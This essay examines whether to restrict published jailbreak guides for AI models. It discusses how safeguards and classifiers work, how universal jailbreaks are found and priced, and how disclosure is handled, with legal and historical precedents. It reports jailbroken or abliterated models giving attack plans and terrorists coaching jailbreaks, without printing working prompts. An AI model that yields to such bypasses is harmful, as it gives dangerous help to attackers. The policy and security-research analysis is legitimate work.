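# Regulating Jailbreak Guides and Misuse Instructions for AI Systems

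## What jailbreak guides are and how they could be restricted

A jailbreak guide is a published text, prompt or tool that helps people get an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do what its developer has tried to prevent, such as explaining how to make a chemical weapon or writing code to break into a computer. Researchers publish guides to expose weaknesses, hobbyists post them for attention, and criminals share them to get the answers that developers block. Governments already restrict some other dangerous know-how, and more capable AI models have raised the question of whether to restrict jailbreak guides too.

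People hold roughly four views on how to handle jailbreak guides. Some would restrict the guides by law, and others would let people publish them freely. Many in computer security favour coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and publishes it after it is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Others would regulate the companies that build the models instead of the guides.

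### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers rely heavily on safeguards, which are the training, filters, access rules and monitoring that keep an AI model from giving harmful help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

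Developers usually protect a model with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and can block them), and have staff review usage records for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such an arrangement for Claude Fable 5, which the US developer released in June 2026. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past them reaches only those requests and must get further past them to obtain anything dangerous.

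A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. The user enters the prompt through the same channel as any other, without needing to break into the developer's computers.

A narrow jailbreak works on few harmful requests, sometimes only one, while a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of their test requests in a single field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They did the work for FAR.AI, a California non-profit that tests safeguards, whose *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) likens a universal jailbreak to "a reusable key". A guide to a narrow jailbreak gives its readers a few answers at most, but a guide to a universal one lets each reader ask different questions, including ones its author never considered.

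Once a developer knows about a particular technique, it can usually block it. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested a method that uses a language model to generate many jailbreaks similar to a few examples of a new one, then adapts the defences to the enlarged set. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, one update covers every user. Such updates cannot reach an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, including by removing its safeguards. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, which led to the model's temporary withdrawal. In a little over two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

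Google has argued that repairing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, arguing that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, so both know the problem first-hand. The Fable 5 repair supports their view, although Anthropic says the technique involved was minor.

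Blocking every technique is much harder, mainly because a request can be phrased in so many ways. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks and calculated that there were more than 100 million valid combinations, not counting methods that adapt to the target's replies. They also expect developers to have patched any exact prompt that circulates widely, but found that the mechanism behind a prompt carries over to new wording. A developer could refuse anything that looks odd, but would then turn away many legitimate users. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* it predicts that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks even for well-defended models.

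Developers have made AI systems harder to jailbreak but have not made them immune. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 commercial AI systems, but also credits developers with greatly increasing the effort an attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found much the same. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) recorded universal jailbreaks in every system its staff had tested. However, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

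The cost also depends on the developer. In July 2026, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 at an estimated $58 each and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000. Finding no jailbreak shows only that the attacks tested did not work. Within days, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

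### Two steps from harm

A jailbreak guide can lead to physical harm only if someone uses it on a model, gets a useful answer, and acts on that answer. A bomb recipe requires fewer steps, since the reader can start building straight away.

The extra step gives a would-be attacker's plan more chances to fail. The developer may already have blocked the technique, or may notice the attempt and close the account. No company is in a position to intervene like this when someone follows a recipe for an explosive. A jailbreak guide can also stop working as soon as a developer updates a classifier, while a recipe does not expire. However, if one model refuses, the reader can try the same guide on another, and FAR.AI's figures suggest that some models will be far easier to jailbreak than others.

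The second step can also fail. The answer may be wrong, or may require skills and materials that the reader lacks. It may also add nothing to what a search engine would have found, in which case the model has provided no uplift, meaning an increase in what a person can do with a tool compared with what they could do without it. Timm and colleagues checked whether the answers they obtained were specific and usable, but did not directly measure accuracy or uplift. They cite earlier research in which jailbroken models gave worse answers than usual, and a newer finding that this drop in quality disappears as models become more capable. If the newer finding holds, bad answers will protect the public less as models improve.

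Anthropic drew a similar distinction in a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it published after Fable 5 returned to service. One score measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the maximum, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Another score measures how much effort an attacker who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Two more measure how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many different tasks it works on.

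On this scale, publication makes a jailbreak more serious, but only if the jailbreak offers an attacker something new. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate as zero today, however widely the jailbreak had been published, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

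The two-step picture fits chemical and biological weapons best, because somebody still has to find the materials and do the laboratory work. It fits cyberattacks less well, because the model's output may be working attack code, and the more of the job the model does, the shorter the second step becomes. With sexual images of children there is hardly a second step, since making the image is already a crime. The comparison also depends on breadth. A bomb recipe is closer to harm than a jailbreak guide, but it covers only one bomb, while a guide to a universal jailbreak may get a model to answer dangerous questions across a whole field.

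### Five kinds of publication

"Jailbreak guide" covers material that a court or legislature would have good reason to treat differently. Five kinds make useful test cases for any proposed rule:

- (a) A research paper that describes a weakness and withholds the prompts. Timm and colleagues published their results in this form. They removed operational details, sent an unredacted version to the leading AI companies before release, and offer it on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers.
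- (b) A working prompt posted openly. Whether a prompt "works" is often in dispute. Shortly after Fable 5's launch a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had got round its restrictions, and posted screenshots. As SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports, Anthropic replied that talking a model out of its refusals leaves the separate classifiers in place, that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general public information.
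- (c) A tool or paid service that automates the bypass, so that the user needs little skill with prompts. FAR.AI built a toolkit of this type for its own testing, and its cost estimates assume an attacker who has the toolkit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also relay a warning from Anthropic that, without legitimate and well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious finder may sell it on a black market.
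- (d) A manual that pairs a bypass with a specified crime. The nearest documented cases concern child sexual abuse images. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the Act of that name, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, discovered a guide in March 2023 to producing such images with one mainstream image model. Users of dark-web forums had shared it widely.
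- (e) Private coaching of people known to be planning a crime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks.

Real cases will fit more than one of these categories. A skilled reader can still learn where to look from a paper that withholds its prompts. Timm and colleagues took most of their building blocks from published research, code repositories and online forums, which they treat as "a supply of mechanisms, not of ready-made attacks". The letters also don't strictly follow the order of severity. An automated tool may give thousands of people a jailbreak without mentioning any crime, while a private coach may reach only a handful of people but knows what they intend to do.

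### Forms that a restriction could take

Criminal law is the most severe way to restrict jailbreak guides. A legislature could make it a crime to publish a guide, supply one to another person, or merely possess one. A possession offence would apply to readers as well as authors, and could cover security researchers who keep examples unless the law made an exception.

Civil law offers two other routes. A developer, or someone injured with the help of a jailbroken model, could sue the publisher for damages. A court could also issue an injunction ordering the publisher to take a guide down or not to publish it. Lawyers call an order that forbids publication in advance a prior restraint.

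Private companies can restrict jailbreak guides without going to court. A social network or code-hosting site can quickly remove a guide under its own rules, though copies may survive elsewhere. AI developers can use their terms of service. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful outputs already violates developers' usage policies, whatever the motive. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares five providers' terms and discusses the complications for security researchers. These terms bind only the people who agreed to them, so they do little to stop someone else from copying a prompt from a forum and reposting it.

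Some developers go further and require people who join their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic forbids participants in its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to disclose a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's equivalent programme has a confidentiality agreement that covers all prompts and findings.

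An embargo is milder. The finder agrees not to publish for a set period, traditionally a few months in computer security, while the developer works on a fix. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is close to an embargo. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement and may publish it once they and Anthropic have agreed on the timing. An embargo suits researchers, who usually want the flaw fixed. It won't restrain someone who is coaching terrorists, and only criminal law is likely to be of much use against such people.

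### The law in December 2026

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom appears to have a general offence of publishing a jailbreak. Both have narrower laws that could cover some guides. One is the UK offence of possessing a manual on sexually abusing children, which Parliament extended in 2026 to AI-generated images. The ordinary law on assisting or encouraging crime also applies, most clearly to private coaching.

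In the US, it is unclear whether even using a jailbreak is legal. An article in Lawfare argues that manipulating a model through prompts can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But when the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reviewed the question in August, no court had ruled on how the Act applies to the most advanced AI models. A publisher therefore cannot be sure whether a guide helps readers commit a crime or only break a company's rules.

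There is also no known bill in Congress to ban jailbreak guides. Legislators have shown more interest in holding AI companies liable. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

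## The case for restricting jailbreak guides

The main argument for restricting jailbreak guides treats them like other dangerous know-how, such as instructions for making a bomb or altering a virus. At its strongest, it has five premises:

1. Safeguards stand between the public and help with serious crimes.
2. A jailbreak guide lets people without special skills defeat those safeguards.
3. A single post reaches everyone at once, and nobody can take it back.
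4. The harm that follows could be grave, including mass deaths.
5. Developers could learn the same lesson from a private report.

If all five are true, publishing a guide helps attackers a lot but helps defenders no more than a private message would. The public would then lose very little from restricting it.

Few people, if any, use this argument to defend a general legal ban. Many researchers and politicians accept some of its premises, but they mostly call for tighter rules on AI models or for researchers to withhold details voluntarily.

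### Who wants restrictions, and on what

*Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, contains some of the strongest language. It warns about large language models (the kind behind chatbots) that were built without safeguards or had them removed. The researchers want governments to treat these models as security risks comparable to "unlicensed weaponry or explosives guides" and to restrict casual access to them, especially for minors.

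The paper compares the models themselves to explosives guides, so the comparison is not a call to ban jailbreak guides. Most of the paper's other demands are for developers, who it says should keep dangerous material out of training data, filter prompts and replies, find ways to make a trained model forget what it has learned, and patch jailbreaks as soon as they hear of them. Fire and colleagues also want developers to publish the results of adversarial tests and to pay bounties, which would give more people a reason to look for jailbreaks.

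Ben-Gurion University's own account of the work, *Proceed with Caution*, also places responsibility "squarely on the providers". It quotes Lior Rokach, one of the four researchers, as saying that governments must regulate dark AI as urgently as unlicensed weapons. A second university account, *Clear and Present Danger*, calls for mandatory oversight and independent testing.

On 22 April 2026, researchers from a counterterrorism centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security showed House members, in a closed-door demonstration, what AI models could do without safeguards. According to a Politico report reprinted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), members could put their own questions to the models. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three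 seconds. The researchers also described asking two models to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. One refused, but the other gave step-by-step instructions.

The model that complied was "abliterated", meaning that someone had altered the model itself to disable its refusal mechanism. A ban on publishing jailbreak prompts would not have prevented this most alarming part of the demonstration, although a ban that also covered instructions for altering models might have.

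The members who spoke afterwards did not ask for either ban. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) quotes August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, as saying that "guardrails need to be attached" and that the government should work with industry. Andy Ogles of Tennessee said that Congress was "light years behind". *The DHS Introduces House Members to Jailbroken AI* (2026), from the AI security newsletter Control Plane, describes two related efforts Pfluger already had under way, neither of which would restrict what anyone publishes. He had asked the Government Accountability Office to study how extremists could weaponise AI, and had sponsored a bill requiring annual assessments of the terrorist threat from it.

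People who test safeguards professionally are more willing to limit publication, but they do so voluntarily. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry body that develops standard tests for AI. They published overall results but withheld the prompts, templates and code, which authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see under controlled conditions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media before the developer has patched it, but they want an embargo with an end date.

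### How well the premises hold up

The claim that safeguards keep the public from getting dangerous help is true of the best-defended models but less true of the market as a whole, as the House demonstration showed, because people can download models that refuse nothing. A guide to jailbreaking a well-defended model matters only if that model can do something the unguarded ones can't. Control Plane puts the gap between open models and the leading ones at a handful of months, but even a gap that short can matter a great deal. Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A jailbreak published during such a gap could give attackers those abilities before defenders had prepared.

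A guide's content determines whether it helps unskilled people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it themselves. The paper predates chatbot jailbreaks, but the idea applies well to them. A prompt that anyone can copy and paste puts almost everybody in the zone, whereas a paper that describes a weakness in general terms helps only readers who can build a working attack from it.

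Control Plane makes a similar point about bombs. An organised group will find the information elsewhere if an AI system refuses to help, while an unstable individual who had never thought of building a bomb may suddenly find it feasible. This is a reason to worry more about ready-made prompts and automated tools than about research papers, though it doesn't show that the individual would succeed.

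Nobody can take a post back, so Maple and colleagues treated every decision to disclose as irreversible. The danger isn't necessarily permanent, though, because the developer may block the jailbreak.

It is unclear how much a restriction would keep from attackers, who may find the same jailbreak themselves or get it from one another. Researchers sometimes add that somebody else would soon have published it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that excuse because everyone in a field could use it at once. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This makes a general rule more attractive than leaving the choice to each author, but the rule would have to work on people who don't want to follow it, and a law in one country would do little about an anonymous author in another. Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonymous jailbreaker who claimed to have beaten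 Fable 5, often posts a jailbreak within hours of a major model's launch.

Jailbreaks vary widely in the harm they can cause. One that gets a model to write insults doesn't justify any restriction, but one that yields competent help with a pathogen might. Maple and colleagues decided what to release by considering the worst realistic harm in each category and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. They were especially careful with weapons of mass destruction, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge holds most people back. The same reasoning would support a law limited to a few fields, but not one covering every jailbreak.

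The premise about private reports is currently the weakest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Even a developer that listens may not warn its competitors, whose models may share the weakness. A government that banned publication without fixing private reporting would keep some guides from attackers but also leave some jailbreaks unrepaired.

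### Information hazards

The worry behind these premises is usually called an information hazard, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, which does damage in other ways, so a fake jailbreak is not an information hazard.

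Several of Bostrom's categories of information hazard fit jailbreak guides. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a working jailbreak prompt. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details. Redacting the prompts from a research paper removes the data hazard but may leave the idea hazard. Even the news that somebody has jailbroken a particular model can help others do the same, because they learn that the attempt is worth making.

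Drawing attention to information that is already public can also make it more dangerous, which is known as an attention hazard. Attackers have many options and limited time, so they benefit when experts identify the most promising ones. This answers the common defence that republished jailbreaks were already on the internet.

But attempts at censorship also draw attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A court order against a jailbreak guide would advertise that the guide works. Bostrom only catalogues the ways information can do harm and does not weigh them against its benefits. Calling a guide an information hazard therefore gives a reason to restrict it, but other reasons may outweigh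 that one.

### Bird flu and other precedents

Governments have sometimes decided that the reasons for restricting information outweigh the reasons against. The United States prohibits teaching bomb-making with criminal intent, and in 1979 it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The United Kingdom criminalizes possessing manuals on sexually abusing children. Biologists have mostly relied on persuasion, and their best-known attempt to withhold research was reversed.

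In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The experiments suggested that the virus could become able to spread more easily between people.

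Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not compel them, but both journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the details to scientists who needed them.

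In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full after a delay. At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, backing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made the results look less immediately useful to an attacker, partly because they clarified that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died from it. Board members had also heard more about how the mutations could help with monitoring wild viruses, and officials had found no practical way to share the details with only some scientists. The Dutch government legally required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad, but granted it in April. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

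Supporters of restriction can fairly say that the delay gave experts time to assess the danger. But the case also shows how much restriction depends on having a private channel, since the board's first recommendation wrongly assumed that the right people could get the details. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues use H5N1 as one of three cases to argue that existing security policies handle dangerous biological information poorly. They recommend assessing the hazard before the research begins, then disclosing the results in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

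DNA synthesis offers a closer parallel to jailbreaking. Companies that make DNA to order screen purchases to stop customers from buying the building blocks of a pathogen. Finding a way around that screening, like finding a jailbreak, exposes a flaw in a safeguard. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) lists releasing such a flaw publicly without a patch as the first thing to avoid. The list also includes setting an impossible deadline for the repair and refusing to report the flaw without a reward. Millett offers these as norms for researchers, and thinks researchers need a reliable place to report what they find.

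### Hacking-tool laws as a template

A legislature that wanted to restrict jailbreak guides could start from existing rules on hacking tools and software flaws. The most widely adopted is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty that the United States, the United Kingdom and dozens of other countries have joined. It requires members to criminalise making, selling or distributing a device or program designed or adapted primarily for breaking into computers, intercepting data, or interfering with data or systems. It also covers passwords and access codes, and possession of any of these items. Countries can opt out of much of the article.

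Article 6 covers only people who act deliberately and without authority, and who intend somebody to use the item for one of the listed crimes. It expressly excludes people who make or share tools for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system, so most security researchers face little legal risk under it.

It would fit jailbreak guides poorly. A tool that automates jailbreaks could count as a program, but a prompt is ordinary text. Persuading a chatbot to explain a poison is not obviously one of the listed crimes, although lawyers disagree about whether jailbreaking amounts to unauthorised access. A legislature could write a new offence that keeps the intent requirement, but this would catch the person coaching terrorists and miss the hobbyist who posts a universal jailbreak to impress people online. An article in Lawfare suggests that criminalising some kinds of AI manipulation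 may require more focus on the offender's state of mind. That proposal concerns people who use jailbreaks, whose intentions are usually clearer than those of people who publish them.

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code worried researchers when it took effect in 2007. It punishes anyone who makes, obtains or distributes passwords or programs whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data illegally, if they do so in preparation for such a crime. The section has no explicit exception for research, and security professionals use many of the same programs as criminals.

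The head of a security company, an academic and a computer user challenged the law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court declined to take up their complaints because the law did not put them at risk. It read the section narrowly. A program must have been made for a criminal purpose, and that purpose must be outwardly visible; being suitable for crime is not enough. A tester who uses real malware with the system owner's permission also commits no offence, since the tester is not preparing a crime. But the court saw a risk of prosecution for people who pass such malware to others whose trustworthiness they cannot assume. Applied to jailbreaks, this reasoning would protect private testing and reports to developers much better than open posting.

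China's rules on security flaws, in force since September 2021, come much closer to a ban on publication. They forbid anyone to publish a flaw in a hardware or software product before the manufacturer has provided a fix, unless the publisher consults the manufacturer and reports to two ministries, which assess the request. They also forbid publishing tools made specifically to exploit flaws in ways that endanger security, and sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the manufacturer. These prohibitions apply whether or not someone intends to help criminals.

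China's rules allow researchers to report flaws to manufacturers and encourage manufacturers to reward them, but include no general exemption for research. Manufacturers must pass what they learn to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the Log4Shell flaw, which an Alibaba engineer had reported to the software's maintainers. Microsoft has suggested that the reporting rules help Chinese state hackers by giving the government early knowledge of unpatched flaws. A similar rule for jailbreaks would avoid the need to prove intent, but it would also give officials working jailbreaks and some control over which ones the public hears about.

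### Why repair weakens the analogy

The comparison with bombs and pathogens is limited because developers can repair a safeguard, but nobody can make the human body resistant to explosives. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, at least once the manufacturer has had time to prepare a patch, because the patch removes the problem and spreads easily. Publishing a way to make a dangerous virus does less good if nobody can develop a vaccine. The difference is even clearer with nuclear weapons, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

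A jailbreak guide contains much of what the developer needs to block the attack. After the developer has blocked it, secrecy protects the public much less, though it may still stop readers from adapting the technique or trying it on a competitor's model. This is a reason to delay publication rather than ban it permanently. Shevlane and Dafoe are more pessimistic about fixing the weaknesses that AI research in general exposes, because much AI misuse exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. But a jailbreak exploits a weakness in a company's product, which is more like a software flaw than a social habit.

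Supporters of restriction can answer that some safeguards cannot be fixed, notably those of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A guide to jailbreaking such a model resembles a method that a researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The publication angered locksmiths because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. But a jailbreak guide may add little for people who can remove the model's safeguards themselves. The analogy with dangerous know-how is most convincing for a universal jailbreak of a leading closed model that its developer has not yet blocked.

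## The case for leaving publication free

Civil libertarians and many security researchers think publication should be free even when it helps some criminals. They argue that companies neglect flaws the public never hears about, while attackers find those flaws anyway. Users and lawmakers also need to know how weak a safeguard is. Jailbreak guides serve defenders, teachers, journalists and satirists, and much of what safeguards block is lawful. Because hardly anyone has proposed banning the guides, most of these arguments come from an older dispute about publishing flaws in software and locks.

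### The dispute over full disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw's details at once, whether or not anyone has fixed it. The practice spread in the 1990s, partly through Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier gives its supporters' version of the history in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). At first, researchers reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, and companies dismissed it as "theoretical". Companies started fixing the flaws only when researchers published everything.

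Schneier argues that a software flaw mostly hurts the company's customers, so the company has little financial reason to fix it until bad publicity makes it expensive to ignore.

Microsoft opposed the publication of security flaws. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who ran its security response centre, called it "information anarchy". According to Schneier's reply, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), Culp wanted researchers to keep the details to themselves and stop arming hackers.

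Companies and some researchers eventually settled on a compromise in which the researcher gives the company time to respond before publishing. Schneier supports this, but thinks it works only if the researcher can still publish when the company does nothing. *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, had already argued that companies act because of the threat of publication. Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* concedes that full disclosure helps attackers and that ego and competition drive much of the debate, but concludes that many companies would neglect security without the threat of publication.

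If the threat of publication is what pressures developers to fix flaws, a ban on jailbreak guides could do harm even if few people wanted to publish one, because developers could safely ignore anyone who reported a flaw. Schneier's economic argument also fits jailbreaks well, since the victim of a poisoning is unlikely to be the developer's customer. xAI sent an automated reply to a report about chemical weapons, which is the kind of behaviour he describes. But governments can also apply pressure, as when Anthropic repaired Fable 5 after the US government ordered it to suspend access. The argument is also much weaker against a short embargo than against a permanent ban, because an embargo leaves the threat of publication in place.

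The compromise has never been entirely stable. *Recent Developments in Full Disclosure* (Schneier, 2011) argued that the "uneasy truce" between researchers and companies was breaking down. *Research Threats*, a running list of legal threats kept by the advocacy group disclose.io, records a newer dispute. Someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws with working attack code. Microsoft responded with a statement mentioning its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with the police. After many in the field took this as a threat, the company said it did not intend to pursue legal action solely over legitimate research.

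### Matt Blaze and the locksmiths

Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Labs, published the master-key method in 2003. His public notice, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), warned that anyone with the key to one lock in a typical office or apartment building could make a key to all of them. Doing so took little skill and left no evidence. The full paper, *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks* (2003), appeared in a computer security journal, but the *New York Times* had already put the story on the front page of its business section.

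Locksmiths were furious about the publication of a method for copying master keys. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) recalls that most of their letters complained both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was far too dangerous to publish. A few also said it couldn't work. Robert Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote that the techniques were more than a hundred years old and familiar to anyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keys. In *Master Key Copying Revealed*, Len Sassaman (2003) wrote that the prevailing opinion in physical security was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face.

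The first two complaints are compatible, although Blaze thought they contradicted each other. A method can be familiar to locksmiths but unknown to most thieves, in which case a newspaper story makes it more dangerous. His better reply was that secrecy had left customers uninformed while burglars and students passed the method around for years. Some descriptions had been online for as long as 15 years. Customers kept buying vulnerable locks for half a century, and better designs failed because nobody knew to ask for them.

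Blaze compared the locksmiths' reaction to that of Army officials in a story the physicist Richard Feynman told about the Manhattan Project. When Feynman showed the officials how easily he could open their safes, they sent a memo telling staff to keep him away from the safes.

The claim that attackers already know the method is less convincing for a new jailbreak than for a century-old trick with keys. Many of the underlying techniques are public, but only one person may know a prompt that defeats a model released yesterday. Supporters of free publication would have to show that others were likely to find it soon.

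Schneier has briefly applied his view to AI. In July 2023 researchers published a method for generating jailbreaks automatically. They developed it on open models, but the jailbreaks sometimes worked on commercial chatbots too. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier worried that people would use the result to argue against open-source AI. He thought that what researchers learn from open systems is essential for strengthening closed ones. He also doubted that anyone would ever fully secure language models against such attacks. If he is right, publication may not lead to a lasting fix, but hiding the weakness from the public is also harder to justify.

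### NXP v Radboud University

In 2008 a Dutch court had to decide whether a company could stop researchers from publishing a flaw in its product. NXP Semiconductors made the Mifare Classic, a chip used in London's Oyster travel card, a new Dutch travel card and building passes around the world. The chip's security depended partly on keeping its design secret. On 7 March, researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, led by Bart Jacobs, cloned a card. They told the Dutch government that day and NXP two days later. On 12 March they warned the public without giving the full details, which they planned to publish in October.

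At first, an NXP director congratulated the researchers with a large bottle of wine and proposed working together under a confidentiality agreement. Jacobs refused to sign because the agreement could have stopped him from talking to journalists or to members of parliament, who were then debating the Dutch travel card. NXP then asked the university to wait until 2010 to publish.

In July NXP sought an injunction against the university and Jacobs personally. It argued that the paper would infringe its intellectual property and endanger everything the chip protected. The court imposed a temporary gag while it considered the case, according to Computable's *Krakers ov-chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008). NXP later said it had wanted only a delay so that customers could protect themselves, Kobie reports in *Oyster card hack is published*. But the university had offered to let an arbitrator set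 the publication date, and Computable reported that NXP refused.

The court in Arnhem ruled for the university on 18 July. *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, from the European digital rights group EDRi, summarises the reasoning. A ban would violate freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights unless NXP convincingly showed a pressing social need for it. The judge thought that informing the public about the chip's serious defects would help people protect themselves, and that any damage would come from NXP making a defective chip rather than from the paper. The judge also found that the university had acted with due care.

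The ruling is a good precedent for academic research but a weaker one for full disclosure. Radboud University (2008) said in its statement on the case that the researchers had informed NXP confidentially in March, held back the details and sent it the paper in June. Someone who posts a universal jailbreak within hours of a model's launch has taken none of these steps. The ruling was also only preliminary, and an English court later granted an injunction against a paper on car immobilisers, as the Dutch law firm SOLV describes.

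NXP did not appeal, and Jacobs presented the paper in Spain that October. The researchers also released a paper on countermeasures, but they and others later developed better attacks. By early 2014, operators of the Dutch travel card were blocking a few dozen manipulated cards a day, and fraud was much lower than with paper tickets. Publication had not wrecked the transport system, though the travel card figures are little evidence of how many thieves used cloned passes to enter buildings.

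In *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer*, Schneier (2008) argued that the ruling would push companies to build better products, because they make security only as good as their customers know to demand. He also noted that other researchers had already exposed the chip's weaknesses and that a Chinese company was selling a compatible one, so secrecy probably would not have kept criminals out for long.

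### Lawful reasons to bypass a safeguard

Civil libertarians' first concern is the speech that a restriction would suppress. *Censoring the technologies of free expression*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech group, argues that laws against AI image generators affect the rights of the people who write the software, use it, share the images or want to see them. FIRE would rather punish particular harms, such as defamation, under existing law than restrict a tool because some people may abuse it. The paper doesn't discuss jailbreaks, but the same reasoning would favour punishing people who use a jailbreak guide to cause harm rather than restricting its publication.

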